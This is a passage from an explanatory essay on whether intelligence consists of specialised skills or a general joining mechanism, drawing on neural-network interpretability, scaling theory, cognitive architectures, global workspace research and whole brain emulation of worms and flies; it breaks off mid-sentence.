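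Only 10 of the 27 features had enough influence to appear in the simplified graphs for all three languages, so their importance varied by language. The synonym features also had to be about four times as active as normal before the answer changed. Still, the results are good evidence that the model does not learn a separate concept of opposites for each language. Shared features were most common in the middle layers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had proportionally more of them than a smaller model did.

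Small networks sometimes replace memorised answers with a general method. Alethea Power and colleagues described this in 2022 and called it grokking. They kept training networks long after the networks had memorised the examples, and accuracy on new problems eventually rose from near chance to almost perfect. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network did modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock.

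On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, one full turn plus 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. Nanda's network did the same on a "clock" with 113 positions, combining the angles with standard trigonometric formulas. This general method had been developing gradually before the network's accuracy on new problems jumped.

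The network's method works for every pair of numbers, including pairs it never saw in training, but the network can only do this one kind of addition. Grokking therefore shows that training can find a general method for a task, not that one method can handle many tasks. Nikankin and colleagues note it is unclear whether results from such specialised networks extend to large language models.

### Learning skills in order of frequency

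*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills or facts, called quanta. Under this proposal, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and learns quanta in order of how often they are useful. The proposal aims to explain why average prediction error, or loss, falls smoothly as models grow, even though some abilities seem to appear suddenly.

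The formula assumes that the usefulness of quanta follows a power law. If *k* is a quantum's place in the order, the probability that it helps with a random prediction is:

p(k) ∝ k^(−(α+1))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and α is a positive number that sets how quickly the probabilities fall. Suppose that each quantum reduces the loss by the same amount whenever the model needs it. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta still makes unnecessary errors on predictions that need the others. Adding up the probabilities of all the quanta it has not learned gives approximately:

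L(n) − L(∞) ∝ n^(−α)

Here L(n) is the loss after learning *n* quanta, and L(∞) is the loss that remains after learning all of them. If α is 1, the probabilities are in the ratio 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The terms for the quanta still to learn add up to about 0.095 after the first 10, 0.049 after 20 and 0.025 after 40. Doubling the number of quanta learned therefore roughly halves the avoidable loss, L(n) − L(∞).

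If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the loss also follows a power law in model size, with the same α. Language models improve much more slowly than in this example. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in the Pythia models. At that rate, doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 6 percent, and halving the loss takes about 4,200 times as many parameters.

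They first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each input contained 100 binary digits and a code for one subtask. The network had to say whether the three digits assigned to that subtask contained an odd number of 1s. The researchers made some subtasks much more common than others, following a power law. Networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, roughly from most to least common, while their average loss fell smoothly.

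This shows that the mechanism can work when the data has the right structure, but language may not have that structure. To look for quanta in a language model, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model had predicted well. They grouped tokens whose predictions depended on the parameters in similar ways. Many of the groups corresponded to recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered list. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but doesn't support it strongly.

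Predictions for most individual tokens improved at several model sizes, not all at once. The theory can explain this if those predictions need several quanta, but then it is hard to distinguish from a theory in which learning is gradual. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in discrete pieces. Other theories of learning also produce power laws. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well, but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps.

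The basic model also treats the quanta as independent, so learning one never makes another easier to learn. If that were true, a language model would be close to a pure ensemble, and it would be hard to explain why training on computer code can improve reasoning about ordinary text.

### Can a narrow model be cut out of a general one?

Two of the same researchers later tested what happens when skills build on one another. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) used four simple tasks. In each, a network had to say whether a particular set of four digits contained an odd number of 1s. A fifth task was to do the same for all 16 digits. A network that can do the first four tasks can solve the fifth by combining their answers.

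When the researchers trained 40 networks on all five tasks, 27 learned the hardest one within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained only on the hardest task did. The networks needed broad training to learn this narrow skill because the easier tasks taught them its parts. The researchers acknowledge that the problem is contrived and that many real tasks don't work this way. A self-driving car, for instance, doesn't have to learn from a library of books first.

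They also tried to separate skills after training. They trained a network on two unrelated families of tasks, then removed the neurons that mattered least to one family. If each skill had its own neurons, the network would have kept its ability at that family and lost the other. But after a little more training, it could often still do some tasks from the other family. How entangled the tasks were depended on the network's random starting weights.

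Further training with a penalty for using many neurons solved this problem in the small networks by concentrating the wanted skill in fewer neurons and removing the unwanted one. The skills were therefore separable in principle, but ordinary training did not reward keeping them apart.

The researchers then tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, into a specialist in the programming language Python. Removing parts of the model and retraining the rest worked better than training a small model from scratch. But after a moderate amount of retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python. The researchers found no clear division between "Python" and "non-Python" neurons.

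This evidence against separate skills is weaker than it may seem. The retraining could have repaired the damage from a poor choice of parts, and the researchers did not check which other abilities the smaller models had kept. Skills can also be separate computations and still share neurons. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether language models are general because they contain many task-specific circuits or because they use a single unified algorithm. They point out that if there is a single algorithm, narrow models may be hard to make as strong as general ones.

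### Language neurons and reasoning neurons

A team led by Badr AlKhamissi borrowed the method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language network. They looked for units in language models that respond more to language than to a comparison input. According to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), disabling these units made the models much worse at language tasks.

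Some neurons matter for specific parts of grammar. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling key neurons for verbs changed the part of speech in 46.3 percent of cases, compared with 4.5 percent for randomly chosen neurons. For adjectives, the figures were 59.2 and 4.1 percent.

AlKhamissi's team had mixed results when they looked for units that specialise in reasoning. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with 46 tasks in six open models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), and physical and social reasoning. The researchers chose these categories because each corresponds to a different network in the human brain.

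For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of similar problems with different answers, like the two sums ending in 15 and 16, and used the gradient method to find the most important 0.1 percent of neurons. These neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9 percent for two tasks in the same category and 3.0 percent for tasks in different categories. They then altered the top neurons for one task and tested the models on the others.

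| Category of the altered neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in that category (percentage points) | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other categories (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

When Han and colleagues disabled language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned as well as before. When they disabled physical reasoning neurons, the models wrote fluent sentences with wrong conclusions. This is a double dissociation like those found in patients with brain damage, except that the damage here was much more precise.

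Shared vocabulary might explain some of the pattern, since physical problems mention objects and social problems mention people. To test this, the researchers ran the same analysis on GPT-2, an old model that represents the meanings of such words but can't solve the reasoning problems. The analysis separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. The divisions between kinds of reasoning therefore seem to depend on the model being able to solve the problems.

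The separation is only partial. Two random lists that each contained 0.1 percent of the neurons would overlap by about 0.05 percent, so the 3.0 percent overlap between categories is about 60 times what chance would produce. Some of this overlap may occur because the important neurons cluster in the same layers, but some neurons probably do work needed for several categories.

The method is also likely to miss general processes. It scores neurons by how differently they respond to two versions of a problem, so a neuron that responds equally to both scores zero, even if it helps with both. A process that keeps track of the instructions, for example, might be essential to all 46 tasks and never appear on any list. The experiment is good evidence that language models contain specialised parts, but it can't show that they contain nothing else.

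Han and colleagues' results are also compatible with Michaud and colleagues' failure to find separate Python neurons. Han and colleagues found small sets of neurons whose loss damages a skill, whereas Michaud and colleagues were looking for everything a skill needs. A skill may depend on much more than those small sets, just as a petrol car needs more than spark plugs to run.

Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation helps a network learn one thing without disrupting another. They argue that saving energy might explain specialisation in brains but can't explain it in language models, because training doesn't penalise a model for using more neurons. If they are right, a single learning rule can produce specialised parts just because the tasks interfere with one another.

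### How much the methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are mostly successes, and even in those they uncovered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also doesn't explain why the attention layers draw on some parts of the text and not others, so it missed one of the most important steps in the question about opposites.

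The 96 percent figure for arithmetic applies only to short sums with two numbers, all of which the model had already answered correctly. It is little evidence of what the same model does when it summarises a contract. Researchers outside Anthropic have started to extend the tracing method, and Neuronpedia describes replications and further work by groups including EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

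The evidence also comes from models well behind the best current models. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024, and the six models in the 2026 experiment date from 2024 and 2025. Most of these experiments examine how a model chooses a single token or a short answer. Newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and could use the same circuits many times in different combinations as they do so.

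## What joins specialised processes into one mind?

A language model that uses the same circuits in different combinations needs some way to combine them, and so does a person. To make a meal, a cook who can read, chop, fry and judge time also has to choose which skills to use, put them in a workable order and pass the result of one to another, so that the quantity she reads determines how much she chops. *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines* (2024) notes that someone who can chop vegetables and fry food can learn to make fries by chaining the two skills. Children start to combine simple visual operations at about three and a half, without explicit training.

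### Agents, blackboards, cycles and broadcasts

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many simple "agents", none of them intelligent by itself. One of his examples is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent named Builder turns on other agents that start the tower, add blocks and finish it. The agent for adding blocks turns on agents that find a block, pick it up and put it in place. Builder only activates the right agents at the right time, and contains no instructions for seeing or grasping.

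Agents can also compete. If Builder and an agent that knocks towers down conflict for too long, the agent above them, which controls play, loses influence and the child may eat instead. Minsky described dozens of such mechanisms but not a complete program, which makes his theory hard to test.

In Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, the specialised parts communicated only by reading from and writing to a shared store of information called the blackboard. One part proposed syllables that might fit the sound, another proposed words that might fit the syllables, and another used grammar to predict neighbouring words. Each proposal had a rating, which later evidence could raise or lower. A scheduler estimated which possible next step would be most useful and ran it. With a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, Hearsay-II interpreted about 90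 percent of its test sentences correctly. Programmers could add a part without rewriting the others, as long as the new one used the blackboard's format.

Other researchers built cognitive architectures, which use the same machinery for memory and control in every task. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed one, Soar, in the early 1980s. In each decision cycle, rules that match the current situation propose actions and preferences among them, and Soar selects one action and carries it out. If the preferences don't settle the choice, Soar treats choosing as a smaller problem to solve. It then saves the solution as a new rule, so it can decide immediately next time.

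In John Anderson's ACT-R, separate modules handle vision, movement, memory and goals. Each module exchanges information with the rest of the system through a buffer that holds one item. The modules can work at the same time, but a central process applies only one rule at a time, and each rule takes about 50 milliseconds. A task that needs 20 rules in a row therefore takes at least a second, and two tasks that both need a rule at the same moment will delay each other.

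Global workspace theory applies a similar idea to the brain. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s, drawing partly on blackboard systems. In the theory, which Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, specialised processors for vision, language and movement mostly work in parallel and without awareness. The workspace selects one piece of information and broadcasts it to all of them, so they can work together on an unfamiliar task. In the neuronal version Dehaene and Naccache developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux, neurons with long connections broadcast the information. These neurons are densest in areas that include parts of the frontal and parietal lobes, where the multiple-demand network also lies.

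The theory predicts that information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. Brain recordings fit this prediction. About 250 milliseconds after someone sees something, the activity either spreads widely and persists or quickly dies away. The same stimulus can produce either result if it is at the threshold of awareness. The workspace also has a small capacity, which would explain why people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

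### Intelligence as a supersystem

Hearsay-II's parts were fairly independent of one another, but Yudkowsky (2002) argues in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* that intelligence is a "supersystem" of subsystems that depend on one another. Many of these subsystems are specialised for jobs inside the mind rather than for tasks in the outside world. He compares them to the heart, which supplies the body with oxygen rather than being specialised for chasing prey. Losing it would kill a person, not just make them a slower hunter.

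Yudkowsky blames many of AI's early failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence the way a few equations explain motion. He thinks researchers favoured methods such as search and neural networks partly because these are useful by themselves, whereas a part of a mind might be useless without the others. If he is right, engineers building a mind one part at a time could not judge from each part's test scores whether the whole would work. He expects a designed AI to begin as a full set of crude subsystems that already work together, and to improve from there.

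He also gives a reason to doubt that differences between people reveal much about these subsystems. If an eye needed five genes, each present independently in 20 percent of a population, only one person in 3,125 would have all five. A complicated organ can therefore evolve only from genes that nearly everyone has. On this view, the g factor describes small variations in machinery that all healthy people share.

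Interdependent parts are harder to test separately, but it can be done. Surgeons can keep a donated heart beating outside the body and check how well it works, because they know what it receives and what it has to deliver. Engineers could test part of a mind the same way if they knew as much about its inputs and outputs. Some parts of a mind are also less essential than a heart, since people can lose most of their language and still reason.

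Large language models have weakened one of Yudkowsky's arguments by learning to do a great deal from training mostly on text. He thought intelligence without senses was a bad approach, partly because early researchers had tried it without success, though he acknowledged that this alone proved little. But the models' success doesn't refute the idea of a supersystem, since the specialised parts that form in training may still depend on one another.

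### Do "experts" correspond to skills?

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain several small networks, called experts, instead of one large one. A router scores each expert for the current token, and only the highest-scoring experts process it. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those from experts with higher scores.

Suppose a router gives four experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the model uses the top two. A common method makes their weights proportional to e² and e¹, or about 7.39 and 2.72. The first expert supplies 73 percent of the mixture and the second 27 percent. Gradient descent trains the router and the experts together.

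The main purpose of this design is to save computation. Mixtral, which Albert Jiang and colleagues at Mistral AI described in 2024, has eight experts in each layer and uses two of them for each token, so it needs only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters per token. The router distributed biology abstracts, philosophy papers and physics articles among the experts in much the same way, although Jiang's team had expected some experts to specialise in particular subjects. Its choices depended more on the form of the text. For instance, it often sent the indentation in computer code to the same expert.

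Other models divide the work more by subject. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2024 that OLMoE, which has 64 smaller experts per layer, used some of them far more than average for scientific papers or computer code. But developers usually also train the router to spread the work across all the experts, which makes it less likely to reserve one for a rare skill. The router chooses again for every token at every layer, and each choice only determines which parameters to use for a small step of processing. That is very different from choosing the next step in a task, such as whether to chop or fry when cooking.

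### A workspace in a language model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, looks for a joining mechanism that nobody built in. The researchers started with one property of the brain's workspace, which is that people can report what is in it. For every token in a model's vocabulary, they looked for a pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to output that token, either immediately or later. Apart from a rescaling step, the formula is:

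score = u · J · h

Here *h* is the model's activity in one layer, *J* is the average effect that small changes in *h* have on the final layer, and *u* is the pattern that the final layer uses to output a particular token. The researchers averaged *J* over 1,000 passages of text, so a high score means the activity generally makes the model more likely to output that token, even if it never does. They named the resulting set of patterns the J-space.

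The researchers then tested whether the model also used these patterns to work out its answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" appeared in its middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the predicted answer on 70 percent of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5, and on 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

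Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping the representation of an idea, such as a spider, would work as well outside the J-space. They represented each intermediate idea by the model's average activity on prompts that implied it, then split this representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The part inside usually accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variation, but swapping it changed 61 percent of the answers as predicted. Swapping the part outside changed 28 percent, and only 6 percent when the researchers stopped the idea from re-entering the J-space.

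A workspace should make the same information available to many processes. Replacing "France" with "China" correctly changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 192 tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded only 76 times, rising to 101 when their strength was doubled. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

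The J-space mattered less for routine work. While the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space patterns at each token. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment judgements barely changed. Mathematics suffered less when the model wrote out its working, probably because it could keep intermediate results in the text.

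The J-space also has limited capacity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six at a time, and only one or two in any single layer.

The comparison with the brain is incomplete. A global workspace is supposed to connect separate specialists, but Gurnee and colleagues did not show that the rest of the model consists of them. The brain's workspace also relies on loops, whereas information passes through a language model's layers in one direction for each token, although the model can reread what it has written. The researchers' method detects only ideas that correspond to single tokens. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are active, but not how the model links them. They also do not know what causes an idea to enter the J-space. They have found a place where processes can exchange results, but not the mechanism that determines what happens next.

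Anthropic also published invited responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache call the work a landmark, though it supports a theory they helped to develop. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, find strong evidence that some representations are unusually available for reasoning and report. But they are less sure that these form a single stream whose contents compete and affect one another, because separate mechanisms might make different representations available. They consider the standard picture of a workspace contested and probably idealised, even for the brain.

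Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team, reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. He argues that we should expect findings like these, since any calculation with several steps has to store its intermediate results, and a consistent format lets many circuits use them. This argument makes the findings more believable, but it also suggests a simpler interpretation, in which the J-space is a working memory and no central process is in charge.

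### Can models combine the skills they have?

Storing an intermediate result is useful only if the next process can use it. In 2023 Dingli Yu, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues introduced Skill-Mix, a test of whether language models can combine skills in new ways. It picks several skills at random from a list of about 100, such as using a metaphor or showing self-serving bias, and asks the model to write a few sentences that use them all on a random topic, such as gardening. There are about 7.5 billion ways to choose five skills from 100 and one topic from 100. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, and Yu's team argued that it could not have seen most of the combinations in training.

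In the same year, Arora and Anirudh Goyal published a theory of why this ability would improve as models grow. They assume that each piece of text needs a random set of skills, so a model that predicts text with fewer errors must be getting better at many skills and combinations at once. In a simplified calculation, a model that fails at each skill 2 percent of the time fails at a combination of five about 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6 percent of the time. If a larger model fails at each skill only 1 percent of the time, it can combine ten skills with about the same failure rate. Arora and Goyal estimate that making a model ten times larger roughly doubles the number of skills it can combine equally well.

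Real text doesn't combine skills at random, and the theory doesn't identify a mechanism that combines them. Skill-Mix is also limited because the skills it tests can appear side by side in a sentence, such as a metaphor and a bias, whereas a task like cooking often requires the result of one step before the next can start.

Several later experiments test such chains by training models with reinforcement learning, and their results differ. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills separately, then tested them on problems that needed both. The models often solved more than 69 percent of the problems that needed one skill, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to the combined problems. Carryover was more likely when the two skills were conceptually similar.

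Practice at combining skills seems to help much more. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model invented functions that each changed a string of letters. Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to chain them. When the training included chains of two, the model also improved on longer chains and on functions that had not appeared in the training chains. Imitating correct solutions to the same problems helped far less.

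*Composition-RL* (2026) found something similar with ordinary mathematics problems. It joined them in pairs, so that a model needed the answer to the first to solve the second. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69 percent after training on these pairs, compared with 40 percent after training on the original problems. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 78 percent, compared with 58.

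But *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a case in which reinforcement could not teach models to combine skills from scratch. The models already had the separate skills for a type of algebra problem, and reinforcement then trained them on chains of three to five parts. Models that had earlier studied worked examples with two parts improved substantially, while the others did not improve at all. This may conflict with Yuan's result less than it seems to, because reinforcement strengthens only what already succeeds some of the time, and Yuan's model could start with chains of two, where a lucky success is more likely.

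A model can also have both skills but fail to identify that a problem needs them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave models examples of simple tasks and of tasks that combined them. Success depended heavily on whether a model identified the combination and matched each skill to the right step.

### Long chains of steps

Even a model that combines skills correctly can fail if a task has too many steps. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and the model never corrects a mistake, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, it has an even chance of completing 693. A small improvement in the reliability of each step can therefore let a model finish much longer tasks.

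In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4 percent of the time. They concluded that it was matching parts of problems it had seen before rather than applying a general procedure.

Models that reason at length before answering do better, but *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, reported that they also fail on hard enough problems. One test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with *n* discs. The models did well with a few discs but failed completely with more. Critics replied that ten discs already require 1,023 moves, so some models may have failed because the answer was too long for them to write or because they cut it short.

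In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a plan when they don't have to make it themselves. They gave models the plan and all the necessary information, so the models only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Many still became less accurate as they went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made them more likely to make new ones. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one go. The best models have improved since then, so the lengths at which these models failed are not fixed limits. But longer chains still give any model more chances to make mistakes, and a model has to notice its mistakes to recover from them.

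### Is the joining mechanism the general part?

A joining mechanism is a good candidate for the general part of intelligence because it has to work with every subject. Soar uses the same decision cycle for all its tasks. Removing J-space patterns from Sonnet 4.5 made it worse at tasks as different as completing analogies, translating and writing sonnets. Yuan's team also found that practice at chaining string functions helped a model chain arithmetic skills it had learned only separately. The compact hypothesis predicts this kind of transfer. On this view, intelligence is the ability to use skills such as reading, rather than the skills themselves.

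The opposing case is that a joining mechanism can do very little alone. Hearsay-II's blackboard and scheduler could not have recognised any words without the specialised parts. Knowing what to do next is often specialised too. A chef runs a kitchen well largely because she knows how long each dish takes, and she might run an airport badly. In Soar, the cycle is general, but the preferences that guide it come from rules about particular tasks. Working-memory training should improve something close to a shared workspace, but it has not convincingly improved people's reasoning.

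In both cases, the mechanism could join many kinds of things but contribute only part of the ability. How much it contributes probably changes with practice. Soar first solves a problem by combining what it knows and then saves the solution as a rule, so its joining mechanism also builds new specialised processes. Children do something similar when they go from sounding out letters to recognising whole words. Researchers could check for this in a language model by training it heavily on one kind of two-step question and then removing its J-space patterns. If the model could still answer those questions but not unfamiliar two-step questions, it would have turned a combination of skills into a new skill.

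## Could intelligence be built by copying a brain?

A copy of a brain would include the brain's specialised processes and whatever joins them, even if nobody understood either. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) is the best-known plan for making such a copy. Researchers have since mapped the entire brain of a fruit fly and built working models from the map, but no model yet reproduces everything a nervous system does, even a worm's.

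### Scan, translate, simulate

Copying a brain would take three steps. Technicians would first preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick and image every slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain, so they could do it only after death. Software would then trace each neuron from slice to slice, find the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another) and estimate properties such as the strength of each synapse. Finally, a computer would use the resulting model to calculate how the activity of every part changes from moment to moment.

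The copy would also need a simulated body and surroundings, which Sandberg and Bostrom expect to be comparatively easy. They estimate that simulating convincing sights, sounds and other sensations would take several hundred trillion operations a second, less than a thousandth of their estimate for the brain's individual neurons.

In their terms, a simulation reproduces a system's outward behaviour, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour. (Serpico and Frixione use the two words the other way round.) They describe a system with two equations:

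x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

Here *x(t)* is the brain's state at time *t*, *I* is its input and *O* is its output. The rule *f* gives the next state, and *g* turns the current state into output. A program simulates the brain if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if its internal states also follow *f*, although it may represent those states differently than the brain does.

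Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on a woman's diary to imitate her. The model may write just like her, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably make something up. An emulation of her brain would contain whatever memory she had of the event.

Brains are noisy and small differences can grow, so even a very good emulation would not behave exactly like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that it behave within the range we would expect from the original. They also distinguish an emulation with the normal abilities of its species from one that keeps a particular individual's memories and skills. The first kind is less demanding and would be enough to produce a general intelligence.

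The main attraction of copying a brain is how little understanding it requires. A programmer can run an old video game on a new computer by emulating the old processor, without knowing how the game works. Similarly, engineers would need to know how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs, but not how billions of neurons together produce a plan or a sentence. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that in practice engineers would also need some understanding of the larger system, to know which data to collect and to check whether the copy was working.

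### How much detail?

Someone who emulates an old processor can ignore the individual electrons in it, because the program depends only on whether each bit is 0 or 1. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Not every system has it. In a turbulent river, small eddies affect the large ones, so a model that leaves out the small ones will go wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that if the brain had no scale below which details stopped mattering, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

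They list 11 levels at which a copy might work and roughly estimate what a human brain would require at most of them. Each level from the fifth to the ninth adds detail to the one before.

| Level | What the copy represents | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level information processing | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | 0.00003 | Unknown |
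| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Individual neurons, their connections and when they fire | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Concentrations of signalling chemicals and other small molecules | 1 million | 10^25 |
| 7 | Amounts of each protein, and which genes are active | 10 million | 10^26 |
| 8 | States of groups of proteins | 100 million | 10^27 |
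| 9 | Where those groups are in the cell | 1 billion | 10^30 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 310 trillion | 10^43 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | Unknown | Unknown |

The storage estimate for the fourth level assumes 10^15 connections, with 8 bytes for each:

10^15 × 8 bytes = 8 × 10^15 bytes = 8,000 terabytes

Four of the bytes identify the neuron at the other end of the connection, and four record the state of the synapse. The figure is approximate. Four bytes can distinguish about 4.3 billion neurons, but Sandberg and Bostrom assume 100 billion, so the program would need either a fifth byte, for a total of 9,000 terabytes, or a shorter way to refer to nearby neurons. Another common estimate is that the brain has 100 trillion connections, which would take only 800 terabytes at 8 bytes each.

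Most people at the workshop thought that an emulation would have to work at the fourth, fifth or sixth level. Two were more optimistic, and two thought that early emulations might need details from the eighth or ninth. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second could in principle run an emulation at the fourth level in real time, but the sixth level would need ten billion such chips.

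### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. It provides much, but not all, of what a fourth-level model needs. Suppose neurons A and B each have ten synapses on neuron C. With this same wiring, C may fire if A and B both excite it, because their signals add up, but the signals may cancel out if A excites C and B inhibits it.

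Electron microscope images show the shapes of cells in detail but contain little information about molecules. They don't directly show which chemical a synapse releases, which receptors detect it, or which ion channels the receiving neuron has. These determine whether a signal excites or inhibits the neuron, and how strongly. Researchers often estimate the strength from the number or size of the synapses. The images can also miss gap junctions, where electricity passes directly from one neuron to another.

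Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin can also change how a whole circuit behaves, switching it on or off or altering its rhythm. *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022) cites neuroscientists who point out that drugs can quickly make people sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing the connectome.

A connectome also records only one moment. It may contain traces of what an animal has learned, but not the rules that change its synapses as it learns. A copy with fixed synapses might recognise a familiar face but would struggle to remember a new one the next day. Engineers would have to work out the learning rules from other experiments and add them to the model.

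### A worm with a map but no emulation

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work. They traced neurons through printed images with coloured pens and combined images from five worms. The map included about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions.

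Forty years later, nobody can calculate everything the worm will do from this map. One reason is that many of its signals don't travel along the wires. Its genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to distant neurons. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate worm neurons one at a time while recording from the others. They measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons, and the results often differed from what the wiring predicted.

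The worm's wiring also varies. Zanichelli and colleagues cite studies in which 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections differed between worms of the same age and sex. This variation makes it harder to know which map to copy, but it is mildly encouraging for emulation. All these worms can crawl and find food, so those abilities can't depend on every connection being exactly right.

The volunteer project OpenWorm started building a digital worm in 2011. Researchers had measured only a small share of the worm's ion channels, so the project had to borrow values from other animals. Its model could crawl, but in the version the team described in 2018, the simulated body sent no sensory signals back to the neurons.

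BAAIWorm, which Mengdi Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, added this feedback. It models 136 neurons in detail, along with 96 muscles, and moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. The researchers checked their models of single neurons against electrical recordings from five real neurons. But they adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from worms, instead of reading those strengths from the connectome. The resemblance is therefore not independent evidence that the model is right.

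Researchers can also predict the worm's neural activity without copying its wiring. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. They estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. These networks are simulations in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, because they match the activity without reproducing what causes it.

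Research on the worm shows that a wiring diagram alone is not enough, but not that emulation is impossible. Zanichelli and colleagues blame the slow progress largely on missing data. Researchers could not control worm neurons with light until 2005, and even now the largest recordings cover only about half of the neurons at once. The worm may also be a poor guide to other animals, because many of its neurons use gradual voltage changes instead of the brief electrical pulses, called spikes, that most neurons in a human brain use.

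### Models built from the fly's wiring

In 2024 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. Reconstructing a fly neuron took researchers an average of 11 hours in 2018, and by 2021 the team had cut the human work to about 19 minutes per neuron.

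Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a model of about 127,400 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when the total passes a threshold. When other neurons fire, the input they send to neuron *i* is approximately:

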